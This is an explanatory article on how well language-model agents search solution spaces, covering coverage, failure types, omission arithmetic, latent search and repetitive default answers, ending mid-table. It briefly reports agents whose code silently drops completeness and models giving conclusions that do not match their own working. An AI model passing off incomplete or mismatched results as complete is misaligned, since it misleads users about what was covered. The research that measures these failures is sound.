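# Whether AI agents can search large solution spaces and check their own work

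## Solution spaces, search and coverage

A search problem involves finding an answer that meets certain conditions among a large number of possible ones. Examples include finding every defect in a program, the shortest delivery route, or a timetable that suits everyone. Computer scientists have had methods for such problems since the 1950s, and some are guaranteed to overlook nothing. People now give many of the same problems to AI agents built on large language models, which have no such guarantee.

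A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly, adding each result to the text so far. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which normally stay the same while the model works on a task. Its only lasting record of what it has tried is therefore the text it is working from. Most recent models write out a long stretch of working before they answer, which researchers call the reasoning trace. Outsiders often cannot see this trace. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) points out that developers who use Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini through a programming interface get at most a summary of it.

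A model alone only produces text, whereas an agent also acts, observes the results and adjusts. Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the prompt, runs the tools the model calls for, stores notes and files, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer, with no outside action, as the limiting case of an agent.

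A test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The guide also distinguishes the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). For example, a transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

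### The orderings of AABBCD

One example of a search task is to list every distinct order of the letters A, A, B, B, C and D. Six different letters would have 6! = 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Swapping the two As or the two Bs makes no visible difference, so each distinct order appears four times among the 720, which leaves 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180.

The solution space is the set of all candidate answers, valid or not. Here it could be all 4⁶ = 4,096 six-letter strings made of A, B, C and D, of which 180 are valid. A search tree arranges these candidates by the choices that lead to them. Its root is the empty string, which has one branch for each possible first letter. Each branch splits again for the second letter, and so on down to the leaves, which are the complete strings.

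Backtracking searches that tree by adding one letter at a time. When a branch is finished or cannot lead to a valid ordering, the program returns to the most recent point with an untried option. After AABBCD, it removes the D and then the C, puts D in fifth place and arrives at AABBDC. When it reaches AAA, it turns back immediately because there are only two As, and this one check rules out all 64 strings that begin that way. A program of a dozen lines can list all 180 orderings this way.

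Suppose a language model answers the same request with 150 different orderings, all correct. Coverage is the share of a defined set that a search has reached, so the model's coverage is 150/180, or 83%. This could happen if the model omitted every ordering that begins with D, since 60 of the valid orderings begin with A, 60 with B, 30 with C and 30 with D. Spot-checking the list would not reveal the omission, because every ordering on it is correct.

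Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave language models this task with various lists and scored them by coverage. They also defined systematic search formally, roughly as a search that obeys the problem's rules, reaches a solution and takes no needless steps.

An external checker is a test, program or proof checker that evaluates a candidate without relying on a language model's opinion. For AABBCD, it only needs to count letters. It would pass all 150 strings without detecting that others are missing, because it checks only the strings it receives. To find the gap, somebody has to remove duplicates and compare the total with 180, which is possible here only because a formula gives that number. Asking the model to review its own list is less reliable, because it may miss the same branch again.

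Most practical tasks have no such formula. Nobody knows in advance how many defects a codebase contains, for example, so the share an agent has found is unknown. One can compute its coverage of something countable, such as the files, but an agent can open every file and still miss half the defects.

Spaces like these grow very fast. AABBCDEF, with two more letters, has 10,080 orderings. Ten different letters have 3,628,800 orderings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program printing a billion orderings a second would take about 77 years to list those for twenty letters. Thirty independent on/off settings in a piece of software allow more than a billion configurations. Past a modest size, no search visits every possibility, but a systematic search, unlike a careless one, has a reason for each region it skips.

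### One solution, the best solution, all solutions

People who ask for a search may want one solution that works, the best solution, or every solution. Wanting every solution includes wanting to know that there are none, or none left to find. The wording of a request often doesn't make clear which they want.

When a task needs only one solution, an answer can be checked without knowing how the solver found it or which options the solver didn't examine. For example, if the task is to order the letters AABBCD so that no two identical letters are adjacent, it is easy to see that ABABCD works. Repeated guessing is a reasonable method for such tasks. Evaluators score it with pass@k, which Anthropic describes as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts.

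A solver that claims to have found the best solution, or all the solutions, must show that no candidate it left unexamined is better or belongs on the list. It may be able to show this by argument, without examining every candidate. For example, one could try all 30 orderings of the letters AAAABC to show that none keeps the As apart, or one could notice that four As need at least three other letters between them and there are only two.

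Checking a solution can take far less computation than proving that none exists, as a problem about Pythagorean triples shows. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a whole triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible up to 7,825. A valid grouping for 7,824 is, in their words, "checkable in a second". For 7,825 they had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ groupings, a number more than 2,300 digits long. Because the two groups are interchangeable, they could fix one number's group and skip half the space. They split the problem into a million cases and refuted each by computer, which took about two days on 800 processor cores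 and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

Refuting a million cases doesn't rule out a solution if a case is missing. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) used a formally verified checker on a reconstructed version of the proof. It took 12 minutes to check that the million cases together cover the entire space, and 2,608 days of computer time to check that each case fails.

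A search can also find the best solution without checking every candidate. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a round trip and a proof that no other order of stops would be even one second faster, according to the map data used. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. One program found a very good tour. Another worked on a relaxed version of the problem, in which the traveller can split in half and take both forks of a road. The relaxed problem still allows every real tour, so its minimum is a lower bound on the length of them all, and the researchers added restrictions that raised this bound. Once the bound reaches the length of a known tour, no shorter tour can exist.

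### Four arrangements

Published results about language models and search come from very different set-ups, and many apparent contradictions between them disappear once the set-up is clear.

In the simplest setup, the model reasons in text alone. It may write a long trace, but it cannot run code, and nothing outside the model records which branches it has finished. Lu and colleagues tested six models this way, the newest from April 2025, using prompts that forbade code and external tools. Their results show how well a model can keep track of its work in its own writing. They did not test whether the same model would list all 180 orderings if it could run code.

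A harness can also keep notes for the model and give it feedback. For AABBCD, it might store a line for each finished branch and send back a message whenever the model repeats an ordering. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tests this idea in a deduction game like Clue, where players identify hidden cards by elimination. Letting the agents consult a table of the remaining possibilities reduced unsupported deductions overall. The benefit depended on the model, though, and GPT-4o-mini made incorrect deductions at a similar rate with and without the table.

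A model can also write and run a search program. It can design the search itself, or it can state what counts as a solution and pass that statement to a solver, a program that specialists have built for searching. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, using 4,577 versions of 100 problems. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex designed its own searches, it returned an answer in 78.1% of the versions and a correct one in 63.4%. When it used Google's OR-Tools solver, it answered about as often (78.6%) but was correct more often (70.2%). The other two models also did better with the solver.

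An agent that runs code can still fail to cover the whole solution space. When the prompt also asked for efficiency, about 16% of the programs with a self-designed search matched a pattern that Wang and colleagues call silent loss of completeness, in which a shortcut replaces the full search without any indication in the output.

At the largest scale, many agents, or many runs of one model, send candidates to an external checker, and the system keeps only those that pass. FunSearch, a 2024 system that evolves programs against a score, is an early example. Wang and colleagues observe that the successes of such systems typically depend on a scoring program made for the problem, a great many samples and the freedom to specialise in one family of problems. With a reliable checker, this method works very well when one solution is enough, since failed candidates use only computing time. It is much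 less helpful for finding every solution. A thousand agents could submit orderings of AABBCD to a checker that rejects every bad one, and the accepted orderings might still include none that begins with D.

### Do the models search at all?

Researchers disagree about what a model is doing when its trace looks like a search. One view is that it is extrapolating from likely text. Its training data contains many worked solutions, including false starts, so it can produce text that looks like a search without keeping track of what it has tried, as a complete search requires. Lu and colleagues lean toward this view, partly because the transformer, the network design behind most language models, has no built-in mechanism for tracking states or backtracking.

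Puzzle experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) lend the view some support. Models given the solution algorithm in the prompt only had to carry it out, but they failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. One model almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, a 31-move puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. River crossing offers more choices per move, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that familiarity with a puzzle matters more than the length of its solution.

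The other view is that search is a procedure that a model can learn or be given. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports on models trained to use a memory or search tool. They extended a learned graph procedure to graphs of 1,000 nodes, but made more limited progress on the Tower of Hanoi, where the answer grows exponentially with the number of discs. The result shows that training can teach a model such a procedure. However, these models were mostly recurrent designs, not transformers, so it remains unclear how far training does the same in commercial models.

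More commonly, a classical algorithm controls the search and calls on the model to propose steps or score positions. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) reviews systems of this kind. Their users have little reason to care whether the model searches on its own.

Some evidence is consistent with both habit and systematic search. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models puzzles with several valid answers, and the models kept returning one of them. This looks like habit, but the answer was often the one an orderly search would have reached first. Hou and Tang describe only the models' outputs, not their internal computation, and outputs on small puzzles probably cannot show which explanation is right. Larger and less familiar problems are a better test, because a model that has learned a search procedure should maintain its coverage until it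 runs out of room to write, while one that extrapolates from likely text should start to miss branches. Lu and colleagues leave open whether systematic search can emerge from training or engineers must build it in.

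## Systematic search and wandering

Lu and colleagues start by describing a problem in a standard way, as a set of possible states, a rule for which states can directly follow which, a starting state, and one or more goals. For the orderings of AABBCD, a state is the string written so far. A move adds one of the remaining letters or, when backtracking, removes the last one. The starting state is the empty string, and the goals are the 180 complete orderings.

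A search is a sequence of states beginning at the start. It hits a dead end when it reaches a state that is not a goal and has no move to anywhere new. Lu and colleagues call a search systematic if it meets three conditions:

- Validity: every step is a permitted move.
- Effectiveness: the search reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: removing any state, alone or with others, would leave an invalid sequence or one with fewer goals or dead ends.

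These conditions suit a request for one solution better than a request for all of them. A model that wrote out AABBCD letter by letter and then stopped would meet all three, even though it had found only 1 of the 180 distinct orderings of those letters. Anyone who wants every solution also needs to measure coverage. A flawless search for an ordering of AAAABC that keeps the As apart would fail on effectiveness, because no such ordering exists.

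### Eight kinds of failure

A search that breaks any of the three conditions counts as wandering. To find out how models wander, Lu and colleagues gave them eight computing tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string, factorising a number, and the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The prompts required the models to write each step in a fixed notation, so that a program could compare the steps with correct ones. The researchers found eight types of failure.

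| Class | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Goes outside the problem, for example past the end of a string |
| Invalid exploration | Procedure omission | Skips part of the space or stops early |
| Invalid exploration | Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Tries something it has already tried |
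| Unnecessary exploration | Infinite self-loop | Repeats the same few steps until it runs out of room |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Uses information that an earlier step has made out of date |
| Evaluation error | Execution error | Makes a slip in arithmetic or in looking something up |
| Evaluation error | Unfaithful conclusion | Gives an answer that does not match its own working |

A small DeepSeek model had to count the letter h in a string of 80 characters. It skipped a passage near the end, invented characters up to position 94 and reported five h's instead of four. Another model had to find the largest number in every run of five consecutive numbers in a list of 30. It miscounted the list as 29 numbers, so it examined only the first 25 of the 26 runs.

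Two models repeated failed attempts at the same 24 Game puzzle, which was to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). One model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, more than once but still found the solution. The other alternated between the same two attempts 90 times, used up its whole allowance of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) and never gave an answer.

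Two papers from 2026 describe similar behaviour. *SokoBench* applies these categories to reasoning models that had to push a box along a corridor. Some repeated the same moves until they reached the token limit, although a simple list of visited positions would have prevented this. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, a Qwen model had to write short programs that met a specification. It failed on three tasks after 179, 414 and 516 proposals, of which only 48, 7 and 2 were distinct. A conventional search tool in the same comparison tried 4,795 candidates on the one task it failed.

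### Does repetition matter?

Necessity is a stricter condition than most practical searches need to meet. Iterative deepening, a textbook search method, searches a tree to depth 1, then starts again and searches to depth 2, and so on. It overlooks nothing and needs little memory, but it would fail the condition because it repeats all its earlier work in every round. This repetition adds only about 11% more work in a tree with ten branches at each point. Double-checking a step also fails the condition, though few people would call it wandering.

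Evidence from reasoning traces also suggests that repetition is a minor fault. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted the traces of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into search trees and labelled the failures in them. The tasks were logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. The model used about 1% of its tokens to derive results a second time. Traces containing such a repeat were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when a trace contained a step that earlier results did not permit.

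Some repetition was harmful. When the model returned to a branch it had already rejected, it was more likely to run out of tokens, and in most of these cases the branch was a dead end. So for Qwen3-8B at least, validity matters far more than necessity for getting the right answer, and repetition is a serious problem mainly when it leaves no room for other steps, as in the 90-fold loop.

### How small omissions add up

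Omissions are more dangerous than repeats, and Lu and colleagues give a formula for how omissions accumulate. They model the search as a binary tree that is *d* decisions deep, with *m* targets among its leaves. The solver has unlimited time, but at each decision it may drop a branch and everything below it. The probability that it does not is *q*.

To reach one particular target, the solver must keep the right branch at every decision on the way. Multiplying the chances together gives q^(d−1). The chance of missing that target is 1 − q^(d−1), and if misses are independent, the chance of missing all *m* targets is that number to the power *m*. The chance of finding at least one is what remains:

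p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The table uses q = 0.99, meaning the solver drops a branch at only one decision in a hundred. The last column, the chance of finding all ten targets, is not part of Lu and colleagues' formula but follows from the same assumptions.

| Depth | One target | At least one of ten targets | All ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 50 | 61% | over 99.9% | 0.7% |
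| 200 | 14% | 77% | about 2 in a billion |

At depth 50, the same solver will almost certainly find at least one of the ten targets but almost certainly not all of them, so shallow tests with many solutions can hide the fault. With ten targets, the success rate stays above 99.5% down to a depth of 89. The solver would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that stopped there, yet if there were only one target at that depth, it would find it only 41% of the time. The fault would appear only on a deeper problem, a problem with one solution, or a task that required every solution.

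### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a simplification. A tree with *d* decisions seems to need the exponent *d* rather than *d*−1, but this hardly changes the figures. The assumption about which branch the solver drops matters more. Lu and colleagues describe the fault as omitting one of the two branches at a decision, while the formula assumes that every omission removes the branch with the target. If the solver is equally likely to drop either branch, half of its omissions are harmless, and the chance of finding one target at depth 200 rises from 14% to 37%.

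The assumption that misses are independent errs in the other direction. Targets in a tree share branches, so one omission near the top can remove many of them, as when a model omits every ordering that begins with D. If ten targets at depth 200 share their first 196 decisions, the chance of finding at least one is about 14%, not the 77% that independence would give, so ten targets are hardly better than one. However, the average share of the targets that the solver finds is q^(d−1) whether or not they are clustered, and this simpler expression is more useful to someone who wants every solution.

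The formula also assumes that the solver never returns to a branch it has dropped. Lu and colleagues noticed models abandoning promising lines of reasoning but had no reliable way to measure it. Li and colleagues measured it and found that Qwen3-8B returned to between a fifth and seven tenths of the branches it had abandoned, depending on the task. If the solver in the table returned to that share of its dropped branches and searched them properly, its chance of finding one target at depth 200 would be between 20% and 55%. Returns were much rarer when the model had wrongly ruled a branch out than when it had wandered off.

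Omissions are not random either, although a constant *q* implies that they are. In the 24 Game, Li and colleagues could predict fairly well when the model was about to abandon a branch. Their classifier scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the main predictor was whether the model had checked its current position. Prediction was less accurate on the other two tasks. Omissions also depend on depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that models playing a two-player game considered many first moves, fewer replies to each, and mostly very little after that. Search order may matter too, as in the puzzles that Hou and Tang set.

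Skipping branches can help a search when the model knows which ones to skip. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. On easy problems, the open model Kimi-K2.5 wrote out about 25 search steps on average and found the right move 27.8% of the time. A search program with no knowledge of Go built trees of nearly 8,000 positions and found it 5% of the time. Kimi explored far less but chose more promising moves to explore. KataGo, a Go program that combines search with a trained neural network, found the right move 49% of the time.

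The formula also predicts that problems become easier as the number of solutions grows, which does not hold for every system. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) tested four puzzle-solving networks on placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Three of the networks always follow the same path from a given input, and they did worse as the number of solutions increased. During training they had seen conflicting answers to the same input and had to merge them into one output. The fourth network, which can take a different path each time, did equally well regardless of the number of solutions. None of the four is a language model, but the result shows that the effect of *m* depends on how a system learned to search.

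The formula shows why a small, steady rate of omission becomes a serious problem in deep searches. But it cannot predict a particular model's performance, because nobody has measured a *q* that stays constant across a real search.

### Listing every permutation

Lu and colleagues tested for omissions directly by asking models to list every ordering, as in the AABBCD example, without using code or tools. The six models were two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (8 and 14 billion weights), QwQ-32B, the full DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers explained the task with a worked example, told the models to think for as long as they liked, and asked them to finish by listing every partial ordering they had considered and every time they had backtracked.

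Coverage fell for every model as the number of orderings grew, though later for o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 than for the smaller models. Lu and colleagues plot the results as curves but don't give coverage figures in the text. They ran the three smallest models ten times per list and the other three only once, so the curves for the strongest models are the least certain.

Two features of the test make the decline hard to interpret. First, the three smallest models could write at most 32,768 tokens. In the required notation, one ordering of eight numbers takes roughly 20 tokens, so the 10,080 orderings of a list like AABBCDEF would need about 200,000. Even a perfect solver could write only about a sixth of them. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is partly about a similar question, whether models fail at reasoning or only run out of tokens. Second, the model writes the scored record after it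 has finished thinking. Lu and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 3.7 try many candidates in the 24 Game but list only a few when it had to report them all. The models may therefore have found some of the missing orderings without reporting them.

Length may not be the whole explanation. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that models would leave items out of lists even with unlimited space, because a model has no sound way to tell when a list is complete unless something fixes the order in which it goes through the items. Length limits make these omissions worse.

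*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests separately whether a model can apply a rule and whether it can list everything that satisfies it. In one test, the model receives a list of words and has to write down every word that satisfies a rule. In the other, it sees the same words one at a time and says whether each satisfies the rule. A model that judges well but lists badly must understand the rule, so the fault lies in how it goes through the words or decides to stop. The gap between judging and listing was widest on tasks involving code. This suggests that when the candidates are countable, users can have ordinary software go through them and ask the model about each one.

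The permutation test dates from May 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Those models are much stronger on related problems. On the combinatorial puzzles in *MathConstraint* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on some types but much lower on others. These scores measure correct answers, not coverage. Current models would probably maintain full coverage on longer lists than o3 did, but how much longer is unknown.

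### Search in hidden states

Besides writing out its reasoning, a model computes internally between one word and the next, passing numbers called hidden states from layer to layer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that these states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. If so, a model whose written reasoning is full of gaps could have searched in a more orderly way than the text suggests.

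The clearest evidence comes from models designed to reason without writing out their steps. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeatedly sends its hidden state through the same four layers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read its answer. Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-option questions and recorded the probability of every option after each of 30 passes.

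The model usually began by spreading its probability across the options and then came to favour one. In 32% of cases it backtracked. Cui and Ye count a case as backtracking if the model favoured one option for at least three passes in a row and later switched to its final answer, which it also favoured for at least three passes. For example, when asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 72% of the switches, the option it gave up was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

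Accuracy was 34% higher in the cases with backtracking. The new answer was correct in 52% of switches, so if the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy in the other cases was about 39%. This does not prove that backtracking caused the difference, since the questions that prompted a switch may have differed in other ways. The model did respond sensibly to difficulty, though, taking 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. When none of the options was right, it did not settle.

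An earlier study of the same model found much less. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and looked for signs that it worked out the 6 before the 7. Both numbers became likely early on, in no clear order. On school mathematics problems, the model solved about 5% without written steps, even with 256 passes, and between 25% and 38% with them, depending on how strict the marking was. The two studies are compatible, since Huginn may be able to weigh up four options it is given but unable to carry a calculation through several steps in its hidden states.

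Patterns that look like search can also be misleading. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined Coconut, a method that replaces written reasoning steps with hidden ones. Earlier researchers had interpreted its hidden states as a search of several paths through a graph at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison model that had fixed placeholders in place of the hidden steps. Removing Coconut's hidden steps barely changed its accuracy on the graph task, from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it did not need them for that task. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Aswal and colleagues did not test Huginn, but their caution applies to Cui and Ye's result, because Cui and Ye read Huginn's hidden states without altering them.

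In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained very small networks from scratch to read a list of statements of the form "A is B" and determine which of two candidates can be reached from a given starting point. The training problems needed 3 to 6 steps, and the harder test problems needed 7 to 12. Networks that reasoned in hidden states did best on the harder problems. The network that wrote out its steps did worst, because it had learned to choose its first step partly by counting the links at each point.

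To test whether the hidden states carried a search, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that were identical except for one swap of links, which reversed the correct answer. They then inserted the hidden state from one problem into the other partway through. In the network that had to answer from its hidden states alone, this often reversed the answer. When the swap was near the starting point, an early insertion was enough, but when it was further along the chain, only later insertions worked. A search moving outward one stretch at a time would produce this pattern.

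This is good evidence that a network can learn to run a search procedure internally and apply it to longer problems than it trained on. But the experiment used four-layer networks trained on a single task, so it does not show that large commercial models do the same.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Cui and Ye's questions had four options and Cheng and Zhang's had two. Such tests can show whether a model considers alternatives, how long it takes to choose one and whether it changes its answer, but not how well it covers a large space, because the candidates are given. The model does not have to produce any, keep track of which ones it has tried or determine when to stop. In Lu and colleagues' formula, picking one of four options is a tree with two decisions, where a solver with q = 0.99 succeeds 99% of the time. Cui and Ye say that nobody has tested whether the same behaviour appears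 in larger models or on open-ended tasks.

Bai and colleagues gave models the same Go problems with four suggested moves and with none. On easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 52.0% with the options and 27.8% without them. On hard problems, removing the options lowered its score from 34.0% to 4.4% and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 33.0% to 19.0%. Bai and colleagues conclude that lists of candidates can hide a model's failures in open search.

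Guessing accounts for much of the gap. A model that knows the answer to 4.4% of the problems and picks at random among four options for the rest would score about 28%, not far below Kimi's 34.0%. By the same calculation, Gemini should have reached 39% on the hard problems with options but scored 33.0%, perhaps because the wrong moves were chosen to be tempting. So the options raised the scores without always making the right move easier to recognise.

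The answer options also hid the effect of difficulty. With four options, Kimi scored 34.0% on the hard problems and 28.4% on the medium ones. Without options, its score fell from 11.0% on the medium problems to 4.4% on the hard ones.

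## Solutions a model can produce and solutions it gives

Suppose three nurses, Ann, Ben and Cleo, must each cover a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cleo cannot work on Wednesday. Four rosters satisfy these rules. If a model returns the same valid roster nearly every time, it may be unable to produce the other three, or it may be able to but rarely do so.

The difference affects what a user should do next. If the model cannot produce the other rosters, asking again is useless, and the user needs a different model or a search program. If the model can produce them but usually gives the same one, changing the prompt may get it to give the others.

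### One answer out of several

Hou and Tang designed their experiments to separate these two explanations, using puzzles whose solutions they already knew. In the 72 symbolic puzzles, five entities (E1 to E5) each take a different value (V1 to V5), and facts such as "E1 is not in V2" rule out some pairings. These puzzles have two, four or six solutions. Another 48 are grid puzzles in ordinary language, about who lives in which house. They removed clues from these until each had two to four solutions. They told the models that any valid solution was acceptable, and gave each model each puzzle 32 times.

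A model's default solution is the valid answer it gives most often. On the symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the default made up 58–72% of valid answers, depending on the model. A solver that chose evenly would give each solution about 17% of the time on average, but in 32 tries its most frequent solution would be expected to make up 26% by chance. On grid puzzles with four solutions, the default made up 65–78%, compared with 35% for the most frequent solution of a solver that chose evenly.

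Different models often had the same default. The three main models were Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all with freely available weights. Any two of them shared a default on 63–81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two had chosen at random. A second model given the same prompt is therefore a poor source of alternatives.

Leading commercial models repeat themselves too. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 small puzzles, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper positions, to people and to three models, with a hundred runs per model. They scored diversity from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (every solution equally often). People averaged 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.29. On Sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02, so it gave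 nearly the same answer every time. But the human score pools answers from many people, and one person who solved the same puzzle a hundred times might also be repetitive. More reasoning effort did not consistently make the models' answers more varied, and neither did a prompt to answer like a human.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended requests, where nobody can list the valid answers. Earlier researchers argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" because their responses to such requests are so alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this argument compares responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same question naturally resemble each other more than answers to different questions. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real. Puzzles with known solutions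 avoid this problem because a model's choices can be compared with an even spread across the solutions.

### Rare solutions that remain within reach

Hou and Tang tested whether the model could produce the other solutions by adding facts that left only one solution and checking whether the model gave it. In the nurses' roster, for example, adding "Ben works on Monday" leaves only the solution with Cleo on Tuesday and Ann on Wednesday.

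On the symbolic puzzles, the models' average success was between 95% and 100%, even for solutions they seldom gave without the added facts. In the six-solution puzzles, the rarest group made up 4–10% of the answers given without those facts. Success was lower on the grid puzzles, at 77–100%, but the models produced the other solutions about as reliably as their defaults. So the models could produce the alternatives in these puzzles, but they favoured one solution.

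The added facts also make a puzzle easier, so a model that then finds the rare solution may not have considered it when it first answered. Hou and Tang could write these facts only because they already knew every solution, so a user looking for an unknown solution could not do the same.

An earlier answer can strengthen the preference. Hou and Tang kept one of OLMo's answers in the conversation and then posed the same puzzle again. If the earlier answer was the one OLMo gives when it always picks the most likely next word, that answer's share rose by 15 points. If it was a different solution that OLMo had happened to produce, its share rose by 33 points. Success with the added facts changed by less than one point, so OLMo could still produce the other solutions. Starting a new conversation for each request would probably give more varied answers.

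### The order that predicts the default

The default is often the first complete solution that a backtracking search would find by filling in one entity at a time and trying its values in the order the prompt states them. The result depends on which entity the search fills in first.

In the nurses' example, a search in name order puts Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. That leaves Wednesday for Cleo, which the rules forbid, so the search backs up and puts Ben on Wednesday and Cleo on Tuesday. A search that starts with whoever has the fewest options puts Cleo on Monday first, then Ann on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. Programs that solve constraint problems have long used this fewest-options rule because it exposes dead ends early.

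Hou and Tang wrote down both rules' predictions for 48 new puzzles, each presented in four ways, before giving them to any model. In the roughly 150 presentations where the predictions differed, 42–48% of the main models' answers matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. Across all 192 presentations, the fewest-options rule identified the default 63–69% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing.

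The order in which the prompt listed the values also affected the answers. If the days in the roster ran from Wednesday back to Monday, the fewest-options search would put Cleo on Tuesday, Ann on Wednesday and Ben on Monday. When Hou and Tang reversed the values in this way, the share of answers giving the newly predicted solution rose by 38–42 points. Reversing the order of each entity's facts had an effect of only 4–7 points. An orderly search would show this difference, because it tries values in sequence but must check every fact wherever it appears. Explicit instructions about the order in which to try entities and values had an effect of 39–72 points.

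The models' written reasoning suggests that they choose a solution around when they first try an assignment as a guess ("Suppose E4 = V2"). Hou and Tang cut traces off at various places and had the model continue each one 16 times. Around that first guess, the continuations became more likely to reach the original answer, by 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen. This was an exploratory test with only 23 or 24 traces per model.

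The rule leaves a large share of individual answers unexplained. Even a combination of eight search procedures accounted for only about half to three-quarters of the probability of the answers, with random choice making up the rest. The tests also cannot show that the models count options. The facts often mention the entities that have few options (Cleo, for example, is the only nurse with a rule of her own), so a model that attended to frequently mentioned names would behave similarly. On the grid puzzles, three plausible search procedures led to the same solution in 41 of 48 cases, so the defaults there are a weak test of any one procedure.

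Still, a model's default solution changes predictably when the order changes, which is evidence against the idea that it is simply a memorised answer. A model that works through a problem in order and stops at its first solution does well when one solution is enough, but repeating the same request will mostly produce that solution again.

### Spreading the answers

To measure how evenly a model uses the available solutions, Hou and Tang use a score called breadth. If a puzzle has *B* solutions, and *q* is the share of valid answers that give a particular solution, then

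breadth = 1 / (B × the sum of all the q²)

Suppose a model gives the four rosters in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Multiplying by 4 gives 2.08, so breadth is 1/2.08, or 48%. The answers are about as varied as if the model gave 1.9 of the four rosters equally often. Breadth would be 100% if it gave all four equally often and 25% if it always gave the same one.

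Breadth is different from coverage. This model would eventually give all four rosters, so its coverage would reach 100%, but a user would need 29 requests for a 95% chance of seeing any given rarer roster.

Hou and Tang tried several ways to increase breadth. In the table, validity is the share of requests that produced a complete, correct solution, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Change | Breadth, symbolic puzzles | Breadth, grid puzzles | Validity |
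|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle how the prompt presents the puzzle | +28 to +39 | +13 to +26 | Within 3 points on symbolic puzzles; 4 points lower for Qwen on grid puzzles |
| Give the model a random search order | +26 to +42 | +11 to +24 | Mostly little change; 3.7 points higher for OLMo on symbolic puzzles |
| Ask it to choose a solution at random | −2 to +2 | +1 to +5 | Slightly lower for OLMo on symbolic puzzles |
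| Raise the temperature slightly | +2 to +9 | Up to +9 | Up to 8.7 points lower |

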